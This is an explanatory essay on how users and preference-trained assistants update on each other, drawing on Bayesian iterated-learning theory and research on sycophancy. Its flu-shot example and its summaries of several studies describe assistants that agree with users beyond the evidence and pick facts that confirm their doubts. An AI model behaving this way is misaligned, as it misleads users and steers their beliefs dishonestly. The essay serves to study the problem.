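# Whose priors win when users and preference-trained assistants repeatedly update on each other

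## How users and assistants update on each other

The replies of an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude depend on what the user has written so far, and the user's next message depends on what she made of the last reply. When the user states a view, the reply leans toward it or away from it, the user adjusts, and the next round starts from the adjusted view. After many rounds, the two may settle near the user's original view, near the view the assistant gives to everyone, or at a view neither started with.

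Suppose a woman with mild doubts about the flu shot asks an assistant whether to get it this year, and mentions that a colleague spent three days in bed after hers. If she had left out her doubts and the colleague, the same assistant would have recommended the shot and mentioned that her arm might be sore. Instead, it tells her that hesitation is understandable, goes through the side effects, and recommends the shot only in the last line. Some of these side effects are new to her, and she writes back that she is now leaning against it. The assistant then treats skipping the shot as a reasonable choice and offers some questions for her doctor. By the third turn she has decided not to get it, and the assistant drafts a note at her request to the manager who organises the shots at her office.

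Everything in those three replies could be true, but she has gone from a mild doubt to a decision, and the replies have gone from a recommendation to a letter of refusal. If the second reply had stuck to the recommendation and pointed out that the colleague might have caught a cold that week, she might have booked an appointment instead. The outcome depends partly on how firmly each side holds its starting view.

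### Priors, evidence and posteriors

*Bayesian Models of Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines the terms probability theory uses for this. A person's *prior* is her degree of belief in a hypothesis before she sees a piece of evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The *posterior* is her degree of belief after seeing the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over all the hypotheses being considered.

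For a worked case, take some numbers from Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, who build a mathematical model of a user with this sort of doubt. Either the vaccine is safe or it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, three reports in five are worrying; if it is safe, two in five are. Let the user start at 20% for "dangerous" and read one worrying report:

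(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

Each worrying report multiplies her odds by 1.5, so four in a row raise her probability from 20% to 56%. Each reassuring report divides her odds by 1.5, so equal numbers of each leave her at 20%.

*Prior strength* is the number of observations it takes to move someone off her prior. The user who starts at 20% needs four worrying reports in a row before she considers "dangerous" the likelier hypothesis, while a user who starts at 2% needs ten.

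The assistant's *default view* is the position it tends to take when it has no information about the user's opinion. In the example, this is the plain recommendation. The default view plays the same part in the loop as the user's prior, though it's unclear whether a language model has degrees of belief about flu shots at all.

### Why training can tilt replies toward the user

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual stages of training an assistant. A model learns first from a large body of text, then from examples of ideal answers, and then from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Preference training* is the part of this process in which the score represents what people like. Typically, human raters compare two replies to the same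 message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and can then score far more replies than the raters could read.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how raters' bias toward agreement reaches the assistant. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) If raters pick the agreeing reply more often than its accuracy warrants, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. Training then multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If a model agreed with a mistaken claim 30% of the time before this stage, and agreeing replies score one point higher than correcting ones, a moderate training pressure would raise the rate of agreement to about 54%. Doubling the pressure would raise it to 76%. If the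 model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, the same one-point advantage would raise the rate to under 3% at the moderate setting. The bias therefore matters most on questions where the model was already giving both kinds of answer.

This can happen even if the raters don't like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that if most claims in the training data are correct, rewarding agreement with them rewards accuracy, but the model may still learn a broader association between agreement and high scores. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from the raters.

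The resulting fault is called *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or validate the user beyond what the evidence warrants. A reply can also move toward the user for good reasons. If she writes that last year's shot put her in hospital with an allergic reaction, a reply that repeated the default recommendation word for word would be a bad one, because it would ignore the evidence in her message. A reply can also follow an opinion she hasn't stated. Shapira and colleagues count a stance that the wording merely implies, as in "why does everyone push the flu shot so hard?" In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish *agreement sycophancy*, which is excessive assent or flattery, from *perspective sycophancy*, where the reply frames a subject from the user's side without ever saying that she is right. The second kind is harder to notice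 because the reply may contain no objectionable sentence.

### How the assistant updates on the user

An assistant updates on a user most quickly through the text of the conversation. The model processes all the messages so far for every reply, so a doubt raised in the first turn still affects the fifth. The model's weights don't change during the chat, and a new chat with no memory feature turned on starts without that doubt.

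Stored memory carries information from one chat into later ones. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes, which the system mostly wrote when a user told it to remember something. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats unprompted, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system on top of that process. A passing remark can now shape a reply weeks later. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory created from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Temporary chats create no memories, though they can use existing ones unless the user chooses otherwise at the start.

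Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts and saves topics during the chat. A user can pause it, which keeps what is already saved, or reset it, which erases everything. By default, though, Claude does not store health, politics or religious beliefs, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. These include some of the subjects on which drift would worry people most. The woman's doubts about the flu shot would therefore stay in the old chat unless she had turned on memory for sensitive topics.

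Retraining is slower and affects every user. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, and even then a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send the whole conversation to training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, it also keeps conversations that users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for up to five years and may train on them. In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs ratings directly as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of several changes and said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

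One user's thumbs-up has almost no effect on a model that learns from millions of people. But if many users lean the same way, retraining can shift the model's default view, and then even users who never questioned the old answer get the new one. They can't undo this shift by resetting their own settings. People also publish text they wrote with an assistant's help, and later models learn from it. This is a case of *iterated learning*, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner.

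### How the user updates on the assistant

The user gets facts and arguments from the replies, which is mostly what she came for. How much a fact should change her beliefs depends on how it reached her, and she can't easily tell that from inside a chat.

Chandra and colleagues break a round of conversation into four steps. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to how strongly she holds it. The chatbot draws a few relevant facts, then chooses one to mention, and she updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the chatbot draws two reports each time and mentions a worrying one whenever she has voiced a worry and there is one to mention. Every report she hears is true. If she assumes the report was picked at random, she multiplies her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 1.5 and goes from 20% to 27%. But at least one of the two reports is worrying 84% of the time if the vaccine is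 dangerous and 64% of the time if it is safe, so she should multiply her odds by only about 1.3, which would take her to 25%. The error is small in one round, but a user at 27% voices the worry more often than a user at 20%, so the chatbot more often selects worrying reports for her.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) illustrates the error with an old puzzle from psychology. A person sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. She guesses "going up by two". An obliging assistant then offers 8-10-12, which fits both her guess and the actual rule in the paper's version, "all even numbers", so she can't use it to tell the two apart. The example 2-8-14, which fits only the actual rule, would have shown her the mistake. If someone keeps picking examples because they fit her guess, she grows more confident without getting closer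 to the rule. She would get closer over time if the examples came from a source that ignored her guess.

She may also count the assistant's agreement as a second opinion. That agreement is worth very little unless the assistant would have said the same to someone who held the opposite view, and few users check this. She forms a view of the assistant as well as of the vaccine, so if she suspects flattery, she can discount what she reads, provided she guesses roughly how much flattery there is.

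A user's posterior at the end of one chat is her prior at the start of the next. The loop can therefore continue even with an assistant that stores nothing, because she types what she took from the last conversation into the new one.

### Where the loop can end

Put both parties on a scale from 0 (nobody should bother with the flu shot) to 100 (everybody should have it). Say the user starts at 40 and the assistant's default view is 90. There are several places they could end up:

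1. **The user's prior.** She is still at 40 and the replies have come down to meet her.
2. **The model's prior.** She has moved up to about 90, and the replies have stayed there.
3. **A compromise.** Both settle somewhere in between, at 65 perhaps.
4. **Amplification.** She ends at 10, further out than either party began. Or she stays at 40 and is now certain of what she had only suspected.
5. **The truth, where there is one.** Both end where a careful reading of the evidence would put them, wherever they started.

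They also might not meet at all, with her at 40 and the replies at 90 until she gives up on the subject.

A researcher who measures views only at the end can't tell these apart. If the user and assistant are both at 65, the user's view may have moved up or the assistant's replies may have moved down, so the researcher needs both starting views. The user's is easy to get by asking her before the chat. Getting the assistant's takes more care. The researcher has to ask the question in many fresh chats, because replies vary, and word it so that it doesn't reveal a stance. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot is likely to say yes to "are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" and also to the same question with "shorter" in place of "longer".

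Once the starting views are known, two fractions describe each round. *Accommodation* is how far the assistant's reply moves from its default view toward the user's view, as a fraction of the gap between them. If the assistant's default is 90 and the user is at 40, a reply at 65 has an accommodation of one half, and a reply at 30 overshoots the user's view, so its accommodation is above 1. *Susceptibility* is how far the user then moves toward the reply, as a fraction of the gap between her view and the reply. If she reads the reply at 65 and moves from 40 to 45, her susceptibility is one fifth. *Drift* is the lasting change that accumulates over repeated rounds, so researchers can't establish it from a single before-and-after pair and have to measure again later.

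Studies also have to measure how sure the user is, or the second form of amplification will look like no change. And they need a comparison group, since people shift a little just from thinking about a question and answering it twice. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) meets most of these requirements. Participants rated their agreement and confidence on a controversial topic, then either debated a chatbot, debated one that had their personal details, or read a fixed statement against their view, and then rated both again. The model also rated its own agreement and confidence from the conversation history. The design has two gaps for the present question. The chatbot was always assigned a starting position opposed to the participant's, so the study doesn't test the influence of its default view. And the main measure of change is the size of the shift without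 its direction, so moving toward the chatbot counts the same as moving away from it. The study also tracked the distance between the two parties, which recovers some of that information.

The comparison group determines what a study can find out. A comparison with people who read a fixed text shows what conversation adds. An assistant that talks just as much but doesn't adapt is a better comparison for isolating the effect of the feedback loop. Batista and Griffiths include something close to this in their number puzzle, where one group gets sequences from a list fixed in advance, whatever rule they guess.

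### Matters of fact and matters of opinion

Only some questions have a true answer on which the user and assistant could converge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each claim a user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. One message about the flu shot can contain several of these types. "It gives you the flu" is invalid, "At my age it isn't worth a day of feeling rotten" is largely a value judgement, and "I felt awful after last year's" reports an experience that nobody else can check. An assistant can correct the first, respect the second and sympathise with the third without being sycophantic. An assistant that treats all three alike will mishandle at least one, and a researcher who counts every agreement as a fault will mislabel some appropriate responses.

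On factual questions where the model's default view is right, as with the flu shot, a user who defers to the model and a user who learns the truth end up with the same belief. Researchers can therefore distinguish deference from learning only by using questions on which the default view is wrong.

On matters of opinion, nobody can mark the final answer right or wrong. Researchers can still measure whether views move, harden or become extreme, but judging whether those changes are bad takes a separate argument. Jain and colleagues concede that, for perspective sycophancy, the point at which mirroring becomes excessive is a normative question. For example, if a user asks for the best case for her own side of a tax debate, an assistant that provides it has done what she asked, even if she comes away more partisan.

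## Theory: chains of learners who share the same prior

The simplest version of the loop is a one-way chain of people, with no assistant. Each person learns from the one before, settles on a belief, and teaches the next. They all start with the same prior. *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005) proved that such a chain converges to the shared prior, whatever the first person believed. The paper is about language, which each generation learns from the last, but the proof doesn't depend on what is being learned.

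### The convergence theorem

Each learner goes through the same four steps:

1. She sees data that the previous learner produced.
2. She updates her prior on the data by Bayes' rule.
3. She picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability.
4. She produces data of her own from that hypothesis, for the next learner.

A learner who follows step 3 is a *sampler*. If her posterior for a hypothesis is 70%, she adopts it with 70% probability. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, point out that people in learning experiments often choose in roughly this way. The paper's prior is broad and includes whatever a learner has picked up elsewhere, as well as the limits of her memory.

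The probability that a learner adopts hypothesis h′ when the previous learner held h is

T(h → h′) = Σ_d P(d | h) × P(h′ | d)

where the sum runs over all the data d that the previous learner might have produced. P(d | h) is the chance that she produces d, and P(h′ | d) is the chance that the next learner adopts h′ after seeing it.

A chain like this normally has a *stationary distribution*, a set of long-run frequencies to which it settles. To see that this is the prior, suppose that one learner holds each hypothesis h with exactly its prior probability P(h). Then:

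- She produces data d with probability Σ_h P(d | h) P(h), which is P(d).
- The next learner adopts h′ with probability Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d), which by Bayes' rule equals Σ_d P(d | h′) P(h′).
- P(d | h′) adds up to 1 over all possible data, so only P(h′) remains.

The next learner therefore also holds each hypothesis with its prior probability, and so does everyone after her. The chain converges to this distribution from any starting point, as long as learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other. If the data identified the teacher's hypothesis perfectly, nobody would switch, and the first person's view would last forever. Intuitively, the prior wins because every learner applies it again, while the first person's view enters the chain only once.

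### A worked example

Suppose people in a town disagree about which of two buses, A or B, gets to the centre faster. Everyone's prior is 60% for A and 40% for B. Each learner hears one remark from the previous learner, who has an 80% chance of naming the bus she thinks is faster and a 20% chance of naming the other by mistake.

A learner who hears "A" ends up with a posterior for A of 0.48 / 0.56, or 86%. If she hears "B", it is 0.12 / 0.44, or 27%. The transition probabilities follow from these:

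T(A → A) = 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273 = 0.740

T(B → A) = 0.2 × 0.857 + 0.8 × 0.273 = 0.390

If the first person is certain of B, the next four people hold A with probabilities of 39%, 53%, 57% and 59%. If she is certain of A, the probabilities are 74%, 65%, 62% and 61%. Both sequences approach 60%, because a 60% probability of holding A stays the same from one person to the next (0.6 × 0.740 + 0.4 × 0.390 = 0.600).

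Individual learners go on switching between A and B forever, but over a long line the share who hold A settles at 60%. In a large population where each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen person, about 60% of people also end up holding A.

This result doesn't depend on which bus is actually faster. If B is faster, 60% of the people in the line still believe A is, even though each of them reasoned correctly from what she heard.

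### How fast the starting view fades

In the example, the share of the first person's influence that remains after each step equals the gap between the two transition probabilities, 0.740 − 0.390 = 0.35, so about 4% is left after three steps. Passing on more remarks slows this decay but doesn't change where samplers end up. If each learner passes on three remarks instead of one, 66% remains after each step, and it takes eight steps to get below 5%. With five remarks, it takes fourteen.

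Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, derive a formula for learners who estimate a quantity, such as an average. It implies that if the prior is worth k observations and each learner sees m, each step preserves m / (m + k) of the distance between the starting view and the prior. For example, if the prior is worth ten observations and learners see four each, 29% of the distance remains after one step and 0.2% after five. If they see forty each, 80% remains after one step and 33% after five.

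The researchers also tested the prediction on people. Participants learned how one quantity depended on another, and each person's answers became the next person's lessons. People tend to expect two quantities to rise together, so every chain started with a rule in which one fell as the other rose. When each learner saw four examples, all five chains switched to a rising rule within ten generations. When each learner saw forty, only four of ten chains had switched after eleven generations. In the other six, the last person still reproduced the falling rule, so an observer who stopped there might have concluded that the starting view had won.

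Even a chain that has reached its stationary distribution can appear to have settled permanently on one language. In simulations by Griffiths and Kalish where each learner saw ten examples, a single language sometimes dominated for hundreds of generations before another replaced it.

### Learners who always pick the likeliest hypothesis

A *maximiser* always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. This change to step 3 alters where the chain ends.

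Suppose the remarks in the bus example are right only 55% of the time. Even a maximiser who hears "B" then has a posterior of 55% for A, so she adopts A. Everyone after her does the same, and a 60% prior leads to 100% agreement on A. If the remarks are right 80% of the time, as before, a maximiser who hears "B" drops to 27% for A and adopts B, while one who hears "A" adopts A. Each learner believes what she hears, mistakes are equally common in both directions, and the chain settles at 50%. Changing the prior to 55% or 75% would not change this result.

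A maximiser's prior therefore gets exaggerated to the extent that the evidence leaves the decision to it, which can happen because there is little evidence or because the evidence is balanced. Suppose the prior favours A and each maximiser hears two remarks, each right 80% of the time. If the remarks disagree, they cancel out and she goes with her prior. Someone who believes A then fails to pass it on only when both her remarks are wrong, which happens 4% of the time, while someone who believes B fails when at least one is wrong, which happens 36% of the time. The chain settles at 90% for A. With three remarks there are no ties, and it goes back to 50%. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found the same jump in a model with three hypotheses and a prior of 70%, 20% and 10%. Maximisers ended at a third each with one observation per learner, and at 83%, 15%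 and 3% with two.

When there are many hypotheses, a few examples rarely identify the right one, and a slight bias can determine the outcome almost completely. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, a conference paper that preceded their 2007 journal article of the same name, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths gave maximisers 256 tiny languages to choose from, four of them perfectly regular. The learners had only a mild bias toward regularity. Each of the four had 1.7 times the prior probability of a completely irregular language, and together they had about 2% of the prior. Those four languages made up 58% of the stationary distribution when each learner saw ten examples, 70% with six, and 84% with three. Often the outcome depended only on how the bias ranked the languages, not on how strong it was.

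This amplification happens without flattery, since nobody in the chain is trying to please anyone. It also makes near-unanimity at the end of a chain poor evidence of a strong bias at the start. For AI systems, much depends on whether language models behave more like samplers or maximisers, which needs to be tested experimentally.

### Evidence from outside the chain

So far the learners have known only what others told them. People in a real town also ride the buses. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, worked out what happens when learners also observe the world and their hypotheses make some observations likelier than others. The chain then settles near

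Σ_x P(h | x) Q(x)

where x is what a learner might observe and Q(x) is how often the world produces it. This is the average posterior a learner would reach from the world's evidence alone. The result is an approximation, and it assumes that each learner sees a representative sample of the world. If she sees nothing of the world, the expression reduces to the prior and the original theorem returns.

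Suppose B really is faster in the bus example, and the learners are again samplers who each hear one remark that is right 80% of the time. Each learner now also races the two buses once, with traffic producing the wrong winner 20% of the time. Belief in A settles at 40%, compared with 60% without the race. (The approximation gives 39%.) If each learner runs three races, belief in A settles at 19%.

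It doesn't fall to zero, however long the line gets. A thousand learners will have run three thousand races between them, but their knowledge doesn't accumulate, because each one passes on a single remark and the next starts again from the 60% prior. A chain that receives outside evidence at every step gets about as close to the truth as one learner would with her own share of that evidence. Outside evidence can therefore correct a loop only if enough of it comes in at every step.

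Perfors and Navarro ran a version with people, who learned made-up words for squares of different sizes and shades. The words came to divide the squares mainly by size when the sizes fell into two clusters, and by shade when the shades did. Each condition had only two chains of twenty people, and the researchers called the results somewhat preliminary. The journal version changed "is" to "can be" in its title, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (2014).

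### Several teachers

Most people hear about the buses from more than one neighbour. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) models samplers who hear each remark from a separately chosen member of the previous generation. The prior is again 60% for A, the remarks are right 95% of the time, and half the population believes in A at the start. If each learner hears one remark, 60% of the population comes to believe in A, which matches the theorem. The share is 82% with two remarks and 98% with three. With three remarks, a prior of only 51% also leads to 98%.

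The outcome again depends on the starting view. With the 60% prior and three remarks, A takes over only if more than about 45% of people believed in it at first. Below that, B takes over, even though everyone's prior favours A.

The cause is a mistake about where the remarks came from. A learner who hears "A", "A" and "B" assumes that one person said all three and slipped once, which would make the remarks favour A by 19 to 1. But she has only learned that two neighbours probably believe in A and one in B. She therefore gives the majority too much weight, which makes it grow. Ferdinand and Zuidema give the same explanation, that these learners hear a mixture of speakers but have no hypothesis that describes a mixture. Smith suggests that the original result might return if learners allowed for several speakers who disagree.

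The takeover also happens only when signals are fairly clear or plentiful. With three remarks that are right only 80% of the time, the population settles at about 66% for A wherever it starts. More data makes the exaggeration worse here, whereas the maximisers choosing among 256 languages exaggerated most when they had the least data. A new model version that learns from millions of users at once has many teachers, so the outcome should depend partly on whether training lets it represent those users as people who disagree.

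### Which assumptions a chatbot user breaks

The theorem assumes that learners choose hypotheses by sampling from their posterior. It also assumes that all learners share the same prior, that each knows how their data were generated, and that each step introduces a new learner. These last three assumptions don't hold when a person talks to an assistant.

In the flu shot example, the user and the assistant start from different views, so the loop has no shared prior to return to. Chains of learners with unequal priors therefore need their own analysis.

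The user is also usually wrong about where the assistant's replies come from. A learner in the chain knows how often her teacher makes mistakes and that the teacher speaks from her own belief. A user often can't tell whether a reply reflects the assistant's default view or the user's own last message, and the user in Chandra and colleagues' model mistakes selected reports for random ones.

The most serious mismatch with the theorem is that the user is not a new learner each round. Each bus passenger starts from the original prior and never hears her own remark again, but the user brings her last posterior to the next round and may count her own opinion, repeated in the assistant's words, as new evidence. An assistant with no stored memory is closer to the learner in the theorem. The theorem's logic suggests that the prior reintroduced at each step has the advantage. In a long series of separate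 chats, that is the assistant's prior, unless its replies just follow whatever the user says first.

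## Theory: chains of learners with different priors

Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When extremists win*, simulated chains of learners with different priors and found that the learners whose beliefs are hardest to change pull everyone else toward their own prior. As a result, the chain often doesn't settle on the average of the learners' priors.

### Half the learners firm, half easily moved

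In the first simulation, learners pick up an invented language with a grammatical rule that its speakers follow only some of the time. The learners are all samplers. Each one hears ten sentences from the previous learner, estimates how often the rule applies, and produces ten sentences for the next learner.

The learners' priors are Beta distributions, a standard way to describe beliefs about a proportion. A learner with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior behaves as if she had already heard *a* sentences that follow the rule and *b* that break it. At first she expects *a* / (*a* + *b*) of the sentences to follow the rule, and her prior strength is *a* + *b*. Half the learners have a Beta(2, 1) prior, so they expect 67% of sentences to follow the rule, but their prior counts only as much as three sentences. The other half have a Beta(1, 10) prior. They expect 9% and are much harder to shift, because their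 prior counts as much as eleven sentences.

The researchers gave the first learner in each chain five sentences of each kind, ran the chain for twenty learners, and repeated this 100,000 times. When all the learners had the same prior, the chain converged to that prior, as the theorem for shared priors predicts. In the mixed chain, 27% of sentences followed the rule, which is below the 38% average of the two priors. The weakly biased learners followed the rule in 36% of their sentences, down from 67% when they learned only from each other, while the strongly biased learners rose only from 9% to 17.5%.

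### Where the 27% comes from

Navarro and colleagues got this number by simulation. It also follows from their model in a few lines of algebra that are not in the paper. If a share x of the n sentences a learner hears follow the rule, then the share she produces is, on average,

w × m + (1 − w) × x

where m is the mean of her prior and w = prior strength / (prior strength + n). So w is the weight she gives to her own prior, and the rest goes to what she heard. With ten sentences, w is 3/13 or 0.23 for a weakly biased learner, and 11/21 or 0.52 for a strongly biased one.

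Once the chain has settled, the average share μ stays the same from one learner to the next. Each learner is equally likely to be of either type, so

μ = ½ [w₁m₁ + (1 − w₁)μ] + ½ [w₂m₂ + (1 − w₂)μ]

which rearranges to

μ = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

With the numbers from the simulation, this is 0.201 / 0.755, or 27%. If a learner of each type hears sentences from a chain at 27%, the first expression gives 36% for the weakly biased learner and 17.5% for the strongly biased learner, which also matches.

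The chain therefore settles on a weighted average of the priors, in which each strongly biased learner counts about 2.3 times as much as a weakly biased one. The formula doesn't include the sentences that the first learner heard. If the two groups have equally strong priors, the weights cancel and the chain settles on the plain average. Ferdinand and Zuidema had already found a plain average for samplers with mixed priors, and Navarro and colleagues think the equal strengths of those priors probably explain it.

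In a mixed chain, unlike one with a shared prior, passing on more data changes where the chain settles. If each learner passes on a single sentence, both types rely mostly on their own priors (w is 0.75 and 0.92) and the chain settles at 35%, close to the plain average. If each passes on a hundred, both types rely mostly on what they hear, but the strongly biased learners still give their prior more than three times as much weight as the others give theirs, and the chain settles at 22%. As the number of sentences grows, the result approaches 21%, or 3 in 14, which is what you get by pooling the imaginary sentences behind the two priors. Navarro and colleagues predicted the outcome from prior strength alone, and the chain fell slightly short of their prediction. The formula accounts for this, since the ratio of the two weights reaches the ratio of the prior strengths only in the limit.

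A conversation is less like a random mixture than like two parties taking turns. If the two types strictly alternate, each hears only from the other:

weak = 0.231 × 0.667 + 0.769 × strong

strong = 0.524 × 0.091 + 0.476 × weak

The solution is about 30% for the weakly biased learner and 19% for the strongly biased one. They never fully agree, because each starts again from her own prior at every turn. But the weakly biased learner has moved 37 points from her prior, and the strongly biased one only 10.

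### One firm learner in twenty

A small minority of learners with a strong prior can shift the whole chain. In another version, 95% of the learners have a Beta(1,1) prior, which favours no particular share of rule-following sentences and carries as much weight as two observed sentences. The other 5% have a Beta(100,1) prior, so they are nearly certain that every sentence follows the rule. The learners' prior means average 52%, but the chain ends up following the rule almost 80% of the time.

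This follows from the formula if each group's weight is multiplied by its share of the population. If learners pass on a hundred sentences each, the result is 78%, and the 5% minority supplies 57% of the total pull. With ten sentences each, the result is 61%. Again, the firm learners have more influence when learners pass on more sentences, because the unbiased majority then copies more of what it hears.

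With maximisers, the rule took over almost completely by the hundredth learner. An unbiased maximiser repeats the share she heard, so her w is zero and only the biased minority pulls the chain. In this model, the minority would eventually win even if it were one learner in a thousand. *Model 16*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the simulation in code, shows a similar skew after twenty learners, with a minority biased against the rule.

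The takeover depends on the firm learners leaning the same way. Navarro and colleagues also simulated populations in which every learner had a different prior. These priors averaged zero, and the learners with the most extreme priors were also the firmest. When the firm learners were evenly split between the two sides, they cancelled out and the average belief stayed at zero. The average moved to 1.4, roughly three quarters of a standard deviation of the original priors, when most of the firm learners were on one side. In both cases the learners ended up more alike than they started.

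### Jurors who can read the last vote

A learner can also be hard to persuade because she doesn't trust what she hears. Navarro and colleagues imagine twelve jurors who pass round a notepad for a secret straw poll. The paper is thin, so each can read the previous juror's vote from the dents. Half the jurors ignore that vote. They think there is a 40% chance that the evidence favours the plaintiff, and vote accordingly. The other half start out thinking the chance is 60% and treat the previous vote as 95% reliable.

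In the long run, a jury of only followers votes for the plaintiff about two thirds of the time, more often than any of them would alone. Each juror treats the previous juror's vote as new evidence, although both sat through the same trial. They also tend to vote as a block, usually for the plaintiff and otherwise for the defendant. The researchers say that individually underconfident jurors become overconfident as a group.

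When the two types are mixed half and half, the vote for the plaintiff settles at 43%, below the 50% average of their priors. (This uses the 95% reliability from the 2017 conference version. The journal article gives 90%, which would raise the 43% to 45%.) The followers now vote for the plaintiff about 45% of the time, and the jurors who ignore the notepad still do so 40% of the time. The weighting formula also works here if m is the level each group reaches on its own. The jurors who ignore the notepad have a w of 1 and the followers have a w of 0.11, so one juror who ignores it counts for about nine followers.

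### Australians and Americans

Before the 2016 Australian election, Navarro and colleagues tested the idea on people by asking 80 participants how likely each of four men was to be prime minister afterwards. Two of them, Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, led the main parties. The other two, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of the United Kingdom, were retired prime ministers. The Australian participants, students in Sydney, gave Turnbull 47% and Shorten 35%. The American participants, online workers, spread their probabilities almost evenly over all four.

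Another 320 people answered after getting advice from a fictional friend who follows Australian politics closely but has had several drinks. The friend's pick was random. Among the Americans, 60% followed it, while the Australians mostly disregarded it and 58% of them chose Turnbull.

The researchers then built chains out of these single answers. If one person answered "Turnbull", the next person in the chain was told that a friend had recommended Turnbull. Turnbull was the most common answer even when only 10% to 20% of the chain was Australian. Americans picked Brown 42% of the time and Turnbull 30% in an all-American chain, but Brown 24% and Turnbull 47% in a chain that was 90% Australian. The Australians' answers changed much less.

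This is good evidence that people who take advice readily end up repeating the views of people who don't, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian model behind the simulations. The all-American chain should have settled near the Americans' own prior, which gave Brown 23%, but it ended at nearly twice that. Nobody took part in a live chain, so the experiment can't show whether people would start to discount advice that had obviously passed through many guessers.

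### "Extreme" means hard to move

Navarro and colleagues call learners with strong priors extremists, but the formula depends on the strength of a prior, and a strong prior can be near 50%. For example, suppose half the learners start out 90% sure of something, with a prior worth ten observations, and the other half start at 50%, with a prior worth a hundred. If each learner passes on ten observations, the chain settles at 64%, which is closer to the moderates' 50% than the plain average of 70% is.

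Real people with extreme opinions do not always hold them firmly either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI system then announced "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and the participants could revise their answers. They moved furthest when their first answer was close to 0% or 100% and the AI contradicted it. A flexible version of Bayes' rule, fitted to the same data, predicted roughly the opposite pattern. A participant who says 97% may be using the end of the slider without being that confident.

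The firm party may also know more. Turnbull did win the election, and the Americans gave better answers in a mixed chain than they would have given among themselves. But the formula has no term for the truth, so the Americans would have followed the firm learners just as readily if those learners had strongly and mistakenly believed that Howard was about to return.

Firmness can also differ between aspects of the same question. In another simulation, learners who differed in how broadly they generalised from examples sorted eight items on a line into two categories. In the mixed chain, they still differed in how consistently they grouped neighbouring items together, but they became almost identical in how unequal they made the two categories. The researchers had not expected this. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, still calls the effect of mixed biases an open question.

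### What makes an assistant hard to move

An ideal learner's prior strength reflects how much evidence supports the belief, but an assistant's need not. A preference-trained model's training data may have included thousands of pages on vaccine safety, and the model may still defer to one sceptical message. In the formula, accommodation is 1 − w, so a sycophantic assistant has a low w and is easily moved, however much evidence it was trained on.

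*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how firmly nine open-weight models hold a belief about a coin. Each model saw 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and then saw new tosses so that the shift in its prediction could be measured. An ideal learner would give the first 64 tosses the weight of 64 tosses in either form. In the models, the list had the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and the count between 9 and 151, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. When a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, the 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If the same holds for opinions, which nobody has established, a one-line memory that a user distrusts vaccines could influence an assistant much more, or much less, than the messages it summarises.

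On some questions, data can overturn the default view fairly easily. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested models by having them predict numbers from examples, some of which contradicted the relationship that the variables' names suggested. A Bayesian observer described the predictions of four of the five models well. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 started out 92%, 90% and 81% in favour of the expected relationship. When the variables had no meaningful names, each contradicting example multiplied the odds against that relationship by 1.52, 1.35 and 1.58. If each example shifts the odds by the same factor when the names are present, about six, eight and four examples would be enough to make the expected relationship less likely than not.

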